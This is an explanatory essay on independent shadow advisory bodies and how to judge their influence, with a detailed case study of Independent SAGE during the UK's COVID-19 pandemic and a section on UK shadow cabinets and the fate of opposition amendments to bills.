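# What independent shadow advisory bodies have achieved, and what that implies for AI oversight

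## What a shadow advisory body is and how to judge its effect

A shadow advisory body is a group outside government that does the work of an official adviser and publishes its own conclusions, to test the official advice or to replace it. The official adviser is a committee, office or institute that a government appoints, such as a panel of doctors on vaccines or an office that forecasts the public finances. Members of the shadow body often have the same training as the official advisers, and sometimes include people who used to sit on the official panel. "Shadow" is used as in "shadow cabinet", the opposition team that mirrors a government's ministers, and doesn't mean secret. Experts have set up such bodies for epidemics, air pollution, interest rates and budgets, and they could do the same for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their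 risks.

Little is known about how much these bodies achieve. Patel (2026) screened 1,569 records on advice under political pressure and kept 17 for *Science Advice in Challenging Settings*, written for the European branch of INGSA, an international network on science advice to governments. Some of the 17 were studies of experts who had broken away to advise from outside, but Patel found that the evidence on whether this works "remains sparse".

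A lobby group also wants to change policy, but it starts from its members' interests and needs only the arguments that serve them. A shadow body starts from the official adviser's question and could, at least in principle, reach the same answer. A think tank picks its own subjects and has no particular official panel to mirror. An official inquiry has a fixed question, but a government or parliament sets it up, and it mostly examines past events. One example is the House of Commons report on the use of scientific advice in the pandemic, which Axios covered in *Pandemic science advice comes under scrutiny* (2021).

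In practice, shadow bodies can be hard to separate from advocacy groups and from government. The Trump administration fired and replaced the clean air panel of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). By July 2026 two advocacy organisations were reconvening former EPA advisers, as Borst (2026) reported in *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*. These experts do the work of advisers while their hosts campaign. A group may also lack independence from government. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has studied science advice for three decades, argued this about a 2020 paper that dismissed a laboratory origin for the COVID-19 virus. In *Proximal Origins, Scientific Integrity, and "Shadow" Science Advice*, Pielke (2024) argued that senior US health officials had helped to bring the paper about and later cited it without mentioning their part. A co-author of the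 paper has published a long defence of how the group worked. If Pielke is right, the group was not a shadow body, because the government was taking advice that it had arranged.

### Official advisers and the reasons for a rival

The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) shows how official scientific advice usually works. Before ministers meet in a crisis, SAGE's scientists turn uncertain evidence into one agreed statement in plain language. The government's chief scientific adviser takes it to the meeting, and ministers decide. In the United States, a 1972 law governs roughly 1,000 expert committees, which cost about $400 million a year according to Scientific American. The law requires balanced advice, disclosure of financial conflicts of interest, and openness to the public.

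*The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy* (Cairney, 2021) applies ideas from the study of interest groups to the UK's pandemic advisers. Insiders keep their access to ministers by following unwritten rules. They argue in private, make modest demands, don't attack decisions once ministers have made them, and accept losing now in the hope of influence later. Outsiders can criticise as loudly as they like, but Cairney sees that freedom mostly as a sign that they had no influence on the policy in the first place.

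Some experts advise from outside government because their official panels have been closed. The Trump administration terminated more than 100 advisory panels in 2025, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the two organisations now hosting former EPA advisers, counted 51 of almost 200 active science committees shut in the administration's first six months. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) describes the end of a federal committee on long COVID, which a patient, Netia McCray, had joined only in 2025. Dismissals like these leave groups of people who already know the subject and each other.

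Secrecy is another reason people form shadow bodies. The UK government at first kept SAGE's membership private, and when the names came out, critics complained that the group was too close to government and too narrow in its expertise. McVitty, in *SAGE shows that public trust in science is as live a question*, discusses that criticism alongside the founding of Independent SAGE, a "shadow body" whose members were public from the start.

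Missing data can be reason enough for a shadow body even when nobody suspects bad faith. Cairney quotes SAGE's minutes of 25 February 2020, in which the group judged that wider surveillance would not much improve its understanding of how many people had the virus. On 13 March it noted that there were more cases than it had expected.

Then there is suspected political pressure. Patel recounts how participants in the advisory process for the EU's green taxonomy, a classification of sustainable investments, walked out and publicly criticised the process when officials constrained it to fit political aims. Such suspicions are hard to check from outside. Many critics believed that UK ministers had ignored their scientists before the first lockdown. Cairney compared SAGE's minutes and papers with policy and found the two closely aligned, but he also found that advisers had kept to what seemed politically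 feasible. Pressure of this kind shapes advice before it is written down, so the minutes would match policy whether or not there had been pressure.

### Four kinds of effect

An invented case helps separate the effects a shadow body might have. A country allows 10 micrograms of lead per litre of drinking water, and its official committee has endorsed that limit. A group of toxicologists and water engineers reviews the evidence in public and proposes a limit of 5.

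Adoption means the government takes up what the shadow body proposed, for example when the ministry lowers the limit to 5. A disclosure effect means the official adviser publishes names, data or reasoning that it had kept private. For example, the official committee might leave the limit alone but release its test results from schools after the group complains that nobody can see them. This effect is easy to overlook because the policy stays the same.

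Substitution occurs when other decision-makers, such as states, insurers or courts, follow the shadow body instead of the official adviser. For example, the ministry does nothing, but three provinces write the limit of 5 into their plumbing codes. Entry into office occurs when members of the shadow body take official posts and bring its proposals with them. After an election, the new minister might hire the group's chair as chief adviser, and the chair brings the limit of 5 with her. The shadow body may deserve some credit, or the minister might have hired her for her expertise anyway.

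### The attribution test

If the ministry lowers the limit from 10 to 6, the group will probably announce a victory. The attribution test is whether the change would have come at the same time without the shadow body.

Political scientists have worked on the same problem for lobbying, and Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, reviewed their methods. One of them takes the distance between what a group wanted and where the government started, then subtracts the distance between what the group wanted and where the government ended up. For the lead limit that gives |5 − 10| − |5 − 6| = 4, which looks like a large success. But the starting point is the wrong comparison. What matters is the policy that would have come without the group:

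effect = |P − C| − |P − F|

where P is the group's proposal, F the final policy and C the policy that would have come anyway. If the ministry had drafted a limit of 6 before the group ever met, C is 6 and the effect is zero. If it had been heading for 8, the effect is 2. Nobody can observe C. The test is a way of estimating it, in five steps.

1. What did the body ask for? The proposal has to be precise enough to fail. Almost any later policy will match "stronger protection", and a group that issues forty recommendations will see some of them come true. It also matters which ones it cared about. Dür points out that a group that wins on 20% of issues may still be influential if those are the issues that matter most to it.

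2. When did it ask, and where was the policy by then? A proposal can't have caused an earlier draft. Early drafts deserve particular attention, because influence often does its work while officials are still setting the agenda, long before the formal decision.

3. Who else asked? Unions, opposition parties, foreign regulators and the official adviser itself may all have wanted the same thing. Public opinion counts here too, since a group with the public behind it can look more powerful than it is.

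4. What do officials say moved them? Their answers need careful handling. Lobbyists tend to exaggerate their influence and officials to deny that anyone influenced them. In research on EU trade policy that Dür cites, campaign groups attributed major influence to business, while business lobbyists grumbled about the power of campaign groups. Minutes and emails from before the decision are worth more than interviews after it.

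5. What happened where no such body existed? If neighbouring countries with similar water and no shadow review lowered their limits in the same year, the group probably changed little. The comparison is never clean, since the neighbours may have read the group's report.

A match between a shadow group's proposal and a later policy does little to show that the group influenced the policy, because experts and officials respond to the same evidence. Suppose nine in ten governments would adopt a policy within a year if a shadow group pressed for it, and eight in ten would adopt it without that pressure. Then eight of every nine governments that did what the group asked would have done so anyway. Experts also tend to propose policies that are already feasible, which makes matches more common.

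It is just as easy to underestimate a group's influence. A group that fails to get what it asked for may still have prevented something worse, and a researcher tracing the causal chain may conclude that a step didn't happen because no document records it. Dür therefore expects this kind of tracing to understate influence and comparing demands with outcomes to overstate it, and recommends using both. Even good studies leave gaps. Maria Green Cowles credited the European Round Table, a club of industrialists, with a causal role in the Single European Act of the 1980s. Her evidence was the group's access to leaders, the similarity between its ideas and the decisions, and the timing. That covers much of the test, but she couldn't observe what would have happened without the Round Table.

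The words "at the same time" in the test also matter, because a shadow body that brings forward an inevitable change has had an effect. In an epidemic, acting a few weeks earlier can make a large difference.

### Pielke's four roles and his worry about trust

A shadow body can also change how people regard experts, whether or not it changes policy. Pielke's account of this starts from four roles an expert can take, which real people only approximate. *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics* (2012) illustrates them with a visitor who asks a local where to have dinner. The pure scientist hands over the official dietary guidelines and takes no interest in the choice. The science arbiter answers the visitor's factual questions, such as which kitchens are still open. The issue advocate argues for one restaurant. The honest broker of policy alternatives sets out the options and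 lets the visitor choose, much as a travel website does.

Pielke regards advocacy as fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to a fifth figure, the stealth issue advocate, who, as he explains in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, hides a preferred outcome behind a claim merely to report the science. He thinks committees do arbitration and honest brokering better than individuals, ideally authoritative committees with good connections to policymakers. A shadow body is a committee, but it usually lacks those connections, and because it often begins in a disagreement with the official advice, it is constantly tempted to advocate. Official panels are tempted too, and Pielke thinks some of them gave in during the pandemic.

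Patel cites a 2019 evidence review that found openness about uncertainties and value judgements can reduce distrust, but can also make people less likely to act on advice, such as advice to get vaccinated. A shadow body that wants its advice adopted therefore has a reason to push a single answer rather than act as an honest broker, even if laying out the choices would win it more trust.

Pielke's evidence on shadow advice comes from EScAPE, a project in which more than a hundred researchers in almost 20 countries examined how governments took scientific advice on COVID-19. In *Improve how science advice is provided to governments* (2023), he reported that shadow science advice had always existed but became prominent in the pandemic, with groups such as Independent SAGE in the UK and Vetenskapsforum in Sweden. Some shadow groups had real expertise, while others gathered around fringe views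 or presented a political agenda in scientific language. He worried that they could damage the legitimacy of expertise and public trust in it. But he acknowledged that they can force governments to be more open, and said shadow advice had improved decisions in the Philippines.

The worry is reasonable, but he raised it as a question for research and did not measure any loss of trust. He also did not want such groups to go away. In *It Is Really Important for Experts to Know When They Are Helping*, an interview for ALLEA, the European academies' federation, he called it proper for experts in a democracy to organise against official policy. He told Axios that official advisers should invite these groups in or formally acknowledge them.

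Pielke's formal definition of shadow advice includes the qualities that are in dispute, since it describes an outside body of "legitimate, authoritative and credible guidance" set up to counter official advice. He counts the Great Barrington Declaration as shadow advice, although many other experts fiercely rejected this 2020 petition to let COVID-19 spread among young, healthy people. It is more useful to define a shadow body by what it does and judge its credibility afterwards.

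### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

A widely used set of tests for that judgement comes from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), which studied how scientific information reached decision-makers in cases that included US water management, North Atlantic fisheries and El Niño forecasting. Information is credible if its audience finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is salient if it bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives in time. It is legitimate if the audience sees the process behind it as fair and unbiased, with due regard for the views of the people concerned. The published article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), argues that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they increase credibility, salience and legitimacy together. *Scientific Advisory Committees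 at the World Health Organization* later applied the scheme to official panels, under the names quality, relevance and legitimacy.

Cash and colleagues think each test has a minimum, and that a high score on the others doesn't make up for falling below it. The governments that the Global Biodiversity Assessment was meant for had little interest in the questions it covered, and they largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that it had too few scientists from those countries, and its credibility did not resolve their objection.

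The tests also depend on who is judging. Most people can't check the science, so they consider who took part, how the group worked and whether it has been right before. A shadow body with well-known members can seem credible from its first day, and it can be salient if it publishes before the minister decides. Legitimacy is harder to establish because the members have usually chosen one another, whereas an official panel is appointed by an elected government and, in the US, is subject to a law on balance and conflicts of interest. Critics are likely to attack a shadow body's legitimacy, judging by how they have treated official advisers. In a study of Swiss crises that Patel reviews, critics of the government's advisers mostly challenged their independence, conflicting roles and lack of openness rather than the science.

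A shadow body can voluntarily follow the official rules by disclosing its members' interests and meeting in public. It can also publish a dissent note, a statement by a member who disagrees with the group's conclusion. Readers can then see that the group didn't pick its members because they all agreed, but a minister who wants to ignore the report can quote the dissenting expert against it.

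## Independent SAGE and the UK's COVID-19 policy

Independent SAGE was a group of about a dozen British scientists who began giving public advice on COVID-19 in May 2020, alongside the government's official committee, SAGE. They wanted more open scientific advice and a tougher policy against the virus. The group had much more success with the first aim than the second, though it is hard to say how much of the new openness it caused.

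### How the group began

In their daily televised briefings, which began in March 2020, ministers repeatedly said they were "following the science". The public could not check this, because the government published none of SAGE's papers or minutes and would not name its members. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser and the chair of SAGE, said all this would be published once the pandemic was over. According to a July 2020 account of the dispute by CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, he withheld the names because a government security body had advised him that publishing them could put the scientists at risk.

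On 24 April the Guardian revealed that Dominic Cummings, Prime Minister Boris Johnson's chief political adviser, and Ben Warner, another political figure, had been attending SAGE meetings. Downing Street said neither had taken part in the discussions. Commentators still worried that politics was shaping the advice before it reached ministers.

David King had been chief scientific adviser to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, and had brought scientists together to advise ministers during the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001. He proposed a body outside government that would do SAGE's work in public. He set it up with help from The Citizens, an activist group founded by Carole Cadwalladr, the journalist who broke the Cambridge Analytica story.

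Accounts differ on when the group began. King told the Times that the idea came in February, when he saw the UK departing from the World Health Organization's advice to test widely. According to NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 Inquiry public hearings* (2023), Anthony Costello, a professor of global health and a founder member, told the public inquiry into the pandemic that the group began in March. He said he had acted because the government had no proper public health approach and seemed willing to let a dangerous virus spread. The group held its first official meeting on 4 May, live on YouTube. So although the group publicly cited secrecy as its justification, some of its founders already disagreed with the policy.

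### Working method, reach and money

Members met online for 90 minutes every Thursday evening. They chose their subjects by consensus, often because a trade union, a patients' group or a member of Parliament had raised them, and wrote reports on topics such as schools, universities and contact tracing. They drafted some reports with the people affected, including teachers and city mayors. The reports drew on existing evidence, not original research.

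Independent SAGE differed from SAGE mainly in choosing its own subjects, while SAGE answered the questions that government put to it. McKee (2023), in *Rule 9 Request to Professor Martin McKee*, told the inquiry that members of Independent SAGE had compared the two groups' advice and found no substantive disagreement. The exception he gave was a disagreement with a different official committee, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), whose view on vaccinating children Independent SAGE rejected. McKee, a professor of public health and a member from the start, thought scientists should be able to tell ministers they were asking the wrong questions.

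The government ended its daily press conferences in late June 2020, and on 26 June Independent SAGE began streaming a public briefing every Friday. One of its two mathematicians, Christina Pagel or Kit Yates, went through the latest data. A new report or a guest speaker followed, and then journalists and the public asked questions.

Much of what is known about the group's reach, finances and quarrels comes from *Covid-19's rebel scientists*, Clarke's October 2021 investigation for the BMJ. By then the group had 160,000 Twitter followers, up from 57,800 in July 2020, and members' names or views had appeared in the media more than 85,000 times. A typical briefing had a much smaller live audience of 1,200 to 1,500 people on YouTube and about 300 on Twitter, and another 10,000 to 20,000 watched later. Most people who came across the group's views must have done so through newspapers and television.

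Independent SAGE operated cheaply. Its members volunteered their time, and The Citizens raised about £40,000 from 1,600 donors, an average of £25 each. The Citizens also provided media support through Cadwalladr and King's son Zack, a public relations executive.

### Did the group make SAGE more open?

The government published the names of SAGE's participants on 4 May, the day Independent SAGE first met. On 29 May it released the minutes of SAGE's first 34 meetings. King has said he doesn't think the timing of the names was a coincidence. If he is right, Independent SAGE had a large effect on government disclosure.

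The demand was specific enough to test, but the dates fit King's account less well than they seem to. According to the UK Government's online list of participants, *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE)* (2020), officials asked everyone for permission to be named and left out those who refused. The list had about 55 names, so officials had probably begun asking before 4 May. They may have known of King's plans by then, since the Times reported them on 3 May, but the Guardian's report on Cummings, published more than a week earlier, had already made SAGE's membership a national issue.

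Many others were also asking for openness. James Wilsdon, a professor of research policy at Sheffield University, called that same day for it to become SAGE's normal way of working. It later became clear that Vallance had long favoured publication. In the Government Office for Science's announcement of 29 May, *Government publishes SAGE minutes*, he called openness about the disease "a social imperative". His support for publication and a scandal that made secrecy embarrassing may be enough to explain the change.

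Deenan Pillay, a virologist at University College London who chaired Independent SAGE in 2021, told Clarke that he wouldn't claim it had influenced the date. But Allyson Pollock, who left the group on bad terms, said it had "achieved a lot" on SAGE's membership and minutes. CRASSH thought the group had probably added to the pressure but that nobody would ever be able to pinpoint the cause.

Hallett (2025) noted in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the inquiry's report on political decision-making, that the Welsh chief medical officer's advice to ministers also began to be published in May 2020. Independent SAGE's campaign was about the committee in London, so this rough comparison suggests that governments were becoming more open for wider reasons.

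The government normally published SAGE's minutes only after an emergency ended, as it did after the 2016 Zika outbreak. SAGE kept meeting about COVID-19 until February 2022, so this practice would have kept the first minutes private for about two years. Instead, the UK Government had published 684 SAGE papers and minutes by 30 April 2021. SAGE members' names would probably have come out within weeks even without Independent SAGE. It deserves a little more credit for the minutes, because by late May 2020 it was holding public meetings that showed what open advice could look like. But Vallance himself wanted the minutes published, which counts against giving Independent SAGE most of the credit.

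Stuart Wainwright, who ran the Government Office for Science, told the inquiry that publishing SAGE's advice had also led to more abuse of its scientists, as reported in openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*.

### Zero COVID, Scotland and the schools

In June 2020 the group endorsed "zero COVID", the policy of suppressing and eventually eliminating the virus, as China and New Zealand were trying to do. It argued that vaccines alone would not be enough in the near term. The UK government never publicly considered the idea, though several left-wing politicians did, including Jeremy Corbyn and Caroline Lucas. Pagel told Clarke that the people who took up the group's recommendations tended to be "the ones without that much power".

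The idea won more support in Scotland. The Citizens named Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, among those who had told Independent SAGE they trusted its advice, and the group's members believed they had more success with the devolved governments than with Westminster. Scotland eased restrictions more slowly than England in the summer of 2020, and its quick, strict local measures that autumn meant it avoided a nationwide lockdown, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*.

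But Sturgeon had other sources of advice. Before Independent SAGE existed, she had asked for an official Scottish advisory group because she found SAGE's advice too little tailored to Scotland and her ministers couldn't question its scientists directly. Wales and Northern Ireland also eased restrictions more gradually than England that summer. Personal ties may have mattered more than Independent SAGE's public YouTube briefings, since Stephen Reicher and Linda Bauld, who both worked with the group, also advised the Scottish government directly. How far their work with Independent SAGE shaped that advice is unknown.

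Schools are a better example of influence that went around the government. Ministers wanted schools in England to start reopening on 1 June 2020. On 22 May the group published a draft report arguing for delay, and its final version estimated that waiting two more weeks might halve children's risk of infection. Members say many schools used the report to justify opening later. That would be substitution, with head teachers and governors following the shadow body instead of the government. But the teaching unions had already been demanding safety measures before any reopening, and some schools would surely have waited anyway, though the report gave them a scientific reason to cite.

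### Did the group shift the debate on lockdowns?

Clarke raised the possibility that the group's media presence and zero-COVID position had helped create the conditions for one of the strictest lockdowns in the world. Wilsdon suggested that this could happen because a stronger argument for lockdown can "pull the centre of gravity" of the debate in that direction. Even if ministers reject the stronger argument, a milder restriction starts to look moderate beside it.

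The first lockdown can't be evidence for this, since it began on 23 March 2020, six weeks before the group's first meeting. Before the second, in September 2020, SAGE advised a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to interrupt the spread. Independent SAGE called for a range of early restrictions in October, but it did not back a circuit breaker until SAGE had done so. Ministers turned the idea down, then imposed a national lockdown in England on 5 November, about six weeks after SAGE's advice, when infections had risen much further.

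The third lockdown, in early 2021, came after the more transmissible Alpha variant drove up cases. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that all four governments had failed to act until infection levels were critical, by which time they saw another lockdown as unavoidable. Governments in that position would have locked down even without Pagel's television appearances.

There are more reasons for doubt. People in all four nations could watch Independent SAGE's Friday briefings, yet their governments acted at different times and with different severity. Johnson was also hearing opposing advice, including from scientists who favoured the approach of the Great Barrington Declaration. And the group rejected the label "pro-lockdown", arguing for better contact tracing, ventilation and paid isolation, which it said would make lockdowns less necessary.

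None of this rules out Wilsdon's idea. A shift in what the public regards as reasonable would leave little trace in meeting minutes, and it might affect how strict a lockdown was rather than when it began. Testing the idea would require polling data that separated the group's audience from everyone else, or documents in which ministers weighed its demands. Without either, the idea remains plausible, though the timing is mostly against it. Members later conceded that any impact on the Westminster government was "at best indirect".

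### The name and the overlap with SAGE

The group began with considerable scientific prestige. King had held the top advisory post, and Richard Horton, the editor of the Lancet, wrote that the group had set "a new standard for science policy making". The first trouble was over its name, which annoyed some SAGE members because it implied that the official committee was compromised. Gavin Morgan, a psychologist on SAGE's behavioural subgroup, was offended. Ian Boyd, a member of SAGE itself, called the name a device to create unnecessary friction and said it had "almost certainly created confusion".

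The name "Independent SAGE" confused people. Broadcasters introduced the group's members as SAGE scientists, and the members had to correct them. When the group's draft report on schools came out, Angela Rayner, Labour's deputy leader, tweeted that SAGE had found 1 June "too soon" for schools to reopen. She tried to clarify, then deleted the tweets after critics accused her of spreading misinformation. King responded to talk of rivalry by saying that the group was working "to supplement existing advice". Members later acknowledged the risk of confusion but kept the name, which had given an unofficial group some of SAGE's authority from the first day.

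The two bodies also shared members. Susan Michie, a health psychologist, belonged to both. Independent SAGE set up its own behavioural group in June 2020, and by October 2021 six of the group's seven members also sat on SAGE's behavioural subgroup. This overlap can reassure outsiders, since the government trusted the same experts, but it makes the word "independent" harder to defend. Pagel said that the two bodies diverged only very rarely. A second committee's agreement adds some confidence, but not much if many of the same people sit on both.

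### The Pollock dispute

Allyson Pollock, a professor of public health at Newcastle University, was a member of Independent SAGE until September 2020. She objected to the group's support for compulsory face coverings that July because she thought the evidence was too weak to justify a new law. She also disagreed about mass testing and questioned the scientific basis of zero COVID. She declined to endorse the reports on masks and testing, and asked to add a note to each explaining her dissent. Bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change allow this, but other members objected.

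On 24 September, in emails that Clarke saw, Pillay described the group as "generally similar-minded experts" who wanted a rapid effect on government policy, and warned that minority reports would "significantly reduce our impact". Gabriel Scally, a public health physician, agreed that their influence depended on speaking with one voice. When the group renewed its membership that month, it did not renew Pollock's.

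The group declined to comment on her departure but said all members had to follow a published code of conduct. It said it knew it had to address uncertainty, but added that vested interests exploit uncertainty, and cited research on how the food, alcohol and gambling industries argue that problems are too complex to regulate.

That is a fair point about lobbying, because a minister can more easily ignore a divided report, but it doesn't answer Pollock, a colleague with a scientific objection. In May Costello had told the Times that the group would "bring together different viewpoints", and the group had criticised SAGE for hiding its deliberations. Four months later it kept a disagreement of its own out of its reports to protect its influence on Westminster, though it had very little influence there.

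The dispute is also about what scientists should do. David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, argued that experts can assess an action's harms and benefits, but that deciding what people should do involves values beyond any one discipline. Pillay said he had held a similar view before the pandemic but had changed his mind. The members openly identified as issue advocates in Pielke's scheme, so the charge of stealth does not fit their policy views. It better fits how they presented agreement within the group.

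### The Citizens and the July 2021 warning

Independent SAGE had named The Citizens on its website as a source of media support. In 2021 the activists began to describe a larger role for themselves. In May Cadwalladr wrote that Independent SAGE was one of several experimental projects The Citizens had been running "in stealth mode". In July The Citizens described itself on its Twitter profile as the group's founder and "producer". François Balloux, a geneticist at University College London and a critic of the group, found this "really problematic", because the group had presented itself as a spontaneous movement of concerned academics.

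The Citizens' own behaviour made things worse. It posted a promotional video for the group with doctored footage of Johnson, Vallance and the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, and removed it after a backlash. It also tweeted a list of JCVI members and invited followers to ask them whether they believed long COVID was "in the mind". One senior scientist called that an invitation to harassment. The Citizens replied that critics had wilfully misread the tweet, and that it had no editorial input into what Independent SAGE said or decided. Clarke reported nothing that contradicts the second claim, but the public had reason to feel it had learned late who was behind the group.

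The best-known charge of alarmism concerns 19 July 2021, when England lifted its last restrictions. Members of the group were prominent among the signatories of a Lancet letter that called the plan "a dangerous and unethical experiment". The letter highlighted a warning that new cases could reach 100,000 a day. Daily cases peaked that summer at around 45,000.

The figure of 100,000 came from the health secretary, not the group, and described what could happen. The group stood by the letter, saying that the country had been fortunate because people did not take full advantage of their new freedoms, and that infection and death rates were still much higher than in most European neighbours. Public caution may well explain some of the gap between the warning and the outcome. But the same explanation could excuse almost any failed warning, and the signatories could have said in advance how much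 depended on public caution.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later took a view closer to the group's on the underlying risk. It concluded that all four governments took a gamble of sorts in the second half of 2021, and that the result would have been disastrous if vaccines had worked less well or if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. The group was reasonable to worry, but the number it gave turned out to be more than double the actual figure.

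### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

Baroness Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, published its Module 2 findings on political decision-making in November 2025. She judged that SAGE "did work well" and needed no fundamental change. It had met 105 times, with contributions from more than 350 scientists, although it was not designed for such a long emergency. The weaknesses she listed included how it recruited and selected participants, who attended, how government commissioned its advice and how little support its scientists received. Ministers also had not given SAGE clear objectives, which limited the use of its advice.

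The inquiry criticised economic and social advice as much more opaque than scientific advice, according to the report's summary, reposted by the local blog East Devon Watch in *Covid Inquiry* (2025). This opacity, together with the phrase "following the science", gave the false impression that ministers were acting on SAGE's advice alone, which may have contributed to the threats and abuse that scientists suffered.

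Hallett recommended that the government keep a register of experts from all four nations and refresh it through open calls for applications. She also recommended that governments routinely publish their scientific, economic and social advice and the minutes of expert groups during an emergency, unless there was good reason not to. Her other recommendations included seats at SAGE for the devolved governments, and security advice and pay for its scientists.

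The UK Government (2026) replied in March that it broadly agreed. It said it already kept a register and would revise its selection methods during the year. It described open calls, which would let unfamiliar people put themselves forward, as a "longer-term ambition", because officials worried about the number of applicants and the cost of assessing them. It cited 2024 guidance that SAGE's papers will be published "as and when appropriate", and promised to publish them as soon as practicable. It made no specific commitment on economic advice. It also left future governments free to withhold material if disclosure might do harm, so the openness of 2020 continues, but with exceptions that ministers can interpret.

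Independent SAGE does not appear in the inquiry's short summary or in its five recommendations on scientific advice, none of which gives outside groups a role. The inquiry did take the group seriously as a source of evidence, calling Costello as a witness and asking McKee in writing about his part in it. McKee criticised SAGE for learning too little from other countries, knowing too little about conditions on the front line and lacking broad public health expertise. The inquiry's recommendation to recruit more widely would go some way towards meeting those complaints. But several of SAGE's own scientists also told the inquiry that SAGE needed more diversity or more public health practitioners, so Independent SAGE can't claim the recommendation as its own.

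### What became of the group

Independent SAGE had no fixed end date, and Pillay said in 2021 that it would last as long as the pandemic did. It was still holding weekly briefings in January 2022. McKee took over as chair early that year but stepped back after a few months because of his workload. King had by then started a similar group on climate change. He told the Guardian that "all 12 members" of Independent SAGE had "become media personalities", and that he hoped the climate scientists would attract the same interest.

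## Shadow cabinets in parliamentary systems

A shadow cabinet has many formal rights, whereas Independent SAGE had none and its members chose one another. In Britain, the second-largest party in the House of Commons becomes the official opposition, and its leader appoints a senior spokesperson for each main government department. Each spokesperson has to criticise the government's policy in one field and outline an alternative, according to the legal blogger ObiterJ's (2026) summary of Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure. The Conservatives have been the official opposition since they lost the 2024 election. On 31 August 2026 their leader, Kemi Badenoch, replaced Mel Stride with Andrew Griffith as shadow chancellor, the counterpart of the finance minister (Lynch, 2026).

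Unlike an expert panel, a shadow cabinet is openly partisan and hopes to replace the people it shadows at the next election. Independent SAGE shadowed advisers, who inform decisions, while shadow ministers shadow the ministers who make them. In Pielke's terms, shadow ministers are open rather than stealth issue advocates.

### Rights, money and talks with officials

The Hansard Society's *Back to Business* (2024) lists the official opposition's privileges in the Commons. Its leader may put up to six questions to the prime minister each week, and the party chooses the subject of debate on 17 of the 20 days a session set aside for opposition parties. The Speaker also gives its amendments priority. *Official opposition*, a guide from the Institute for Government think tank, describes a rarer tool, the humble address, which is a motion demanding that ministers hand over papers. Keir Starmer,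 then Labour's Brexit spokesman, used one in 2017 to demand papers on the impact of Brexit. An opposition can therefore try to force disclosure through a vote, whereas Independent SAGE could only ask for it. But the motion needs a majority to pass, and Labour revived the tool when the government didn't have one.

Since 1975 opposition parties have also received public funding, called Short money, for their work in Parliament. The Members Estimate Committee's *Consolidated list of provisions of the Resolutions of the House* (2026) gives the rates for 2025/26. A party gets £22,853.25 for each seat it won at the last general election and £45.64 for every 200 votes, and the official opposition gets another £1,064,739.30 to run its leader's office. With 120 seats and 7 million votes, roughly the Conservatives' result in 2024, that comes to about £5.4 million a year, more than a hundred times what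 Independent SAGE received in donations. The party can spend the main grant on research, developing alternative policies and shadowing ministers, but not on campaigning.

Civil servants don't normally meet opposition MPs, but before an election the leader of the opposition can ask the prime minister to allow access talks, in which shadow ministers tell senior officials what they plan to do. According to the Institute for Government's *Access talks with the civil service*, officials may ask about a policy's implications but must never advise on it. Robin Butler, the cabinet secretary before the 1997 election, told the New Statesman that the civil service is "receiving rather than transmitting". The prime minister controls the timing. Gordon Brown let the Conservatives start 15 months before the 2010 election, while Labour had 51 days in 2017.

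### Who really changes a bill

Most of what an opposition proposes in Parliament fails, at least formally. *Does the Executive Dominate the Westminster Legislative Process?* (Russell, Gover and Wollter, 2016) covers 4,361 amendments to 12 government bills and draws on more than 120 interviews. Seven of the bills dated from the Labour governments of 2005 to 2010, and five from the first two years of the Conservative-Liberal Democrat coalition. Ministers proposed 886 of the amendments, and Parliament agreed to 839, or 95%. Everyone else proposed 3,475. Parliament agreed to 125 of these and later overturned 99, leaving 26, or 0.7%.

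These percentages reflect only whose name was on each amendment. Typically, an opposition member proposes a change, the minister promises to consider it, the member withdraws it, and the government returns with its own version. Ministers do this partly to get the drafting right and partly to deny the opposition a clear victory. The researchers therefore grouped successive amendments with similar effects into 2,050 "strands" and recorded who started each one. They found that 69% of the government's amendments had little policy substance. Of the more substantive ones, 60% followed pressure from members of Parliament outside the government.

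That 60% includes pressure from government backbenchers, independent members of the House of Lords and committees. *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, by Russell, Gover and colleagues, uses the same data to separate these groups.

| Strands that helped to change policy | 2005–10 (Labour) | 2010–12 (coalition) |
|---|---|---|
| Started by opposition spokespeople | 79 of 820 (9.6%) | 68 of 368 (18.5%) |
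| Started by government backbenchers | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 35 of 106 (33.0%) |
| From outside the government, with one party's support | 7% | 20% |
| From outside the government, with cross-party support | 20% | 33% |

One bill pushed up the coalition figures, because ministers resolved 70 strands at once when they dropped a list of 150 public bodies that they wanted power to abolish. Still, in both periods the opposition started more successful strands than government backbenchers did, because it started so many strands overall. It rarely succeeded alone. Of the 139 successful strands that a single opposition party started, only 20 succeeded entirely within the Commons and without help from government backbenchers. Most of the 139 involved the Lords, where no party has had a majority since the reform of 1999 and the government can lose votes. One Conservative spokesperson said that "the real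 trick" was to get four names on an amendment, one from each main party and one independent.

A low success rate for opposition amendments isn't necessarily a failure. Opposition members told the researchers that they proposed many amendments to make a minister explain the bill, to advertise their own policy, to embarrass the government, or to move a debate to a time when the press was watching.

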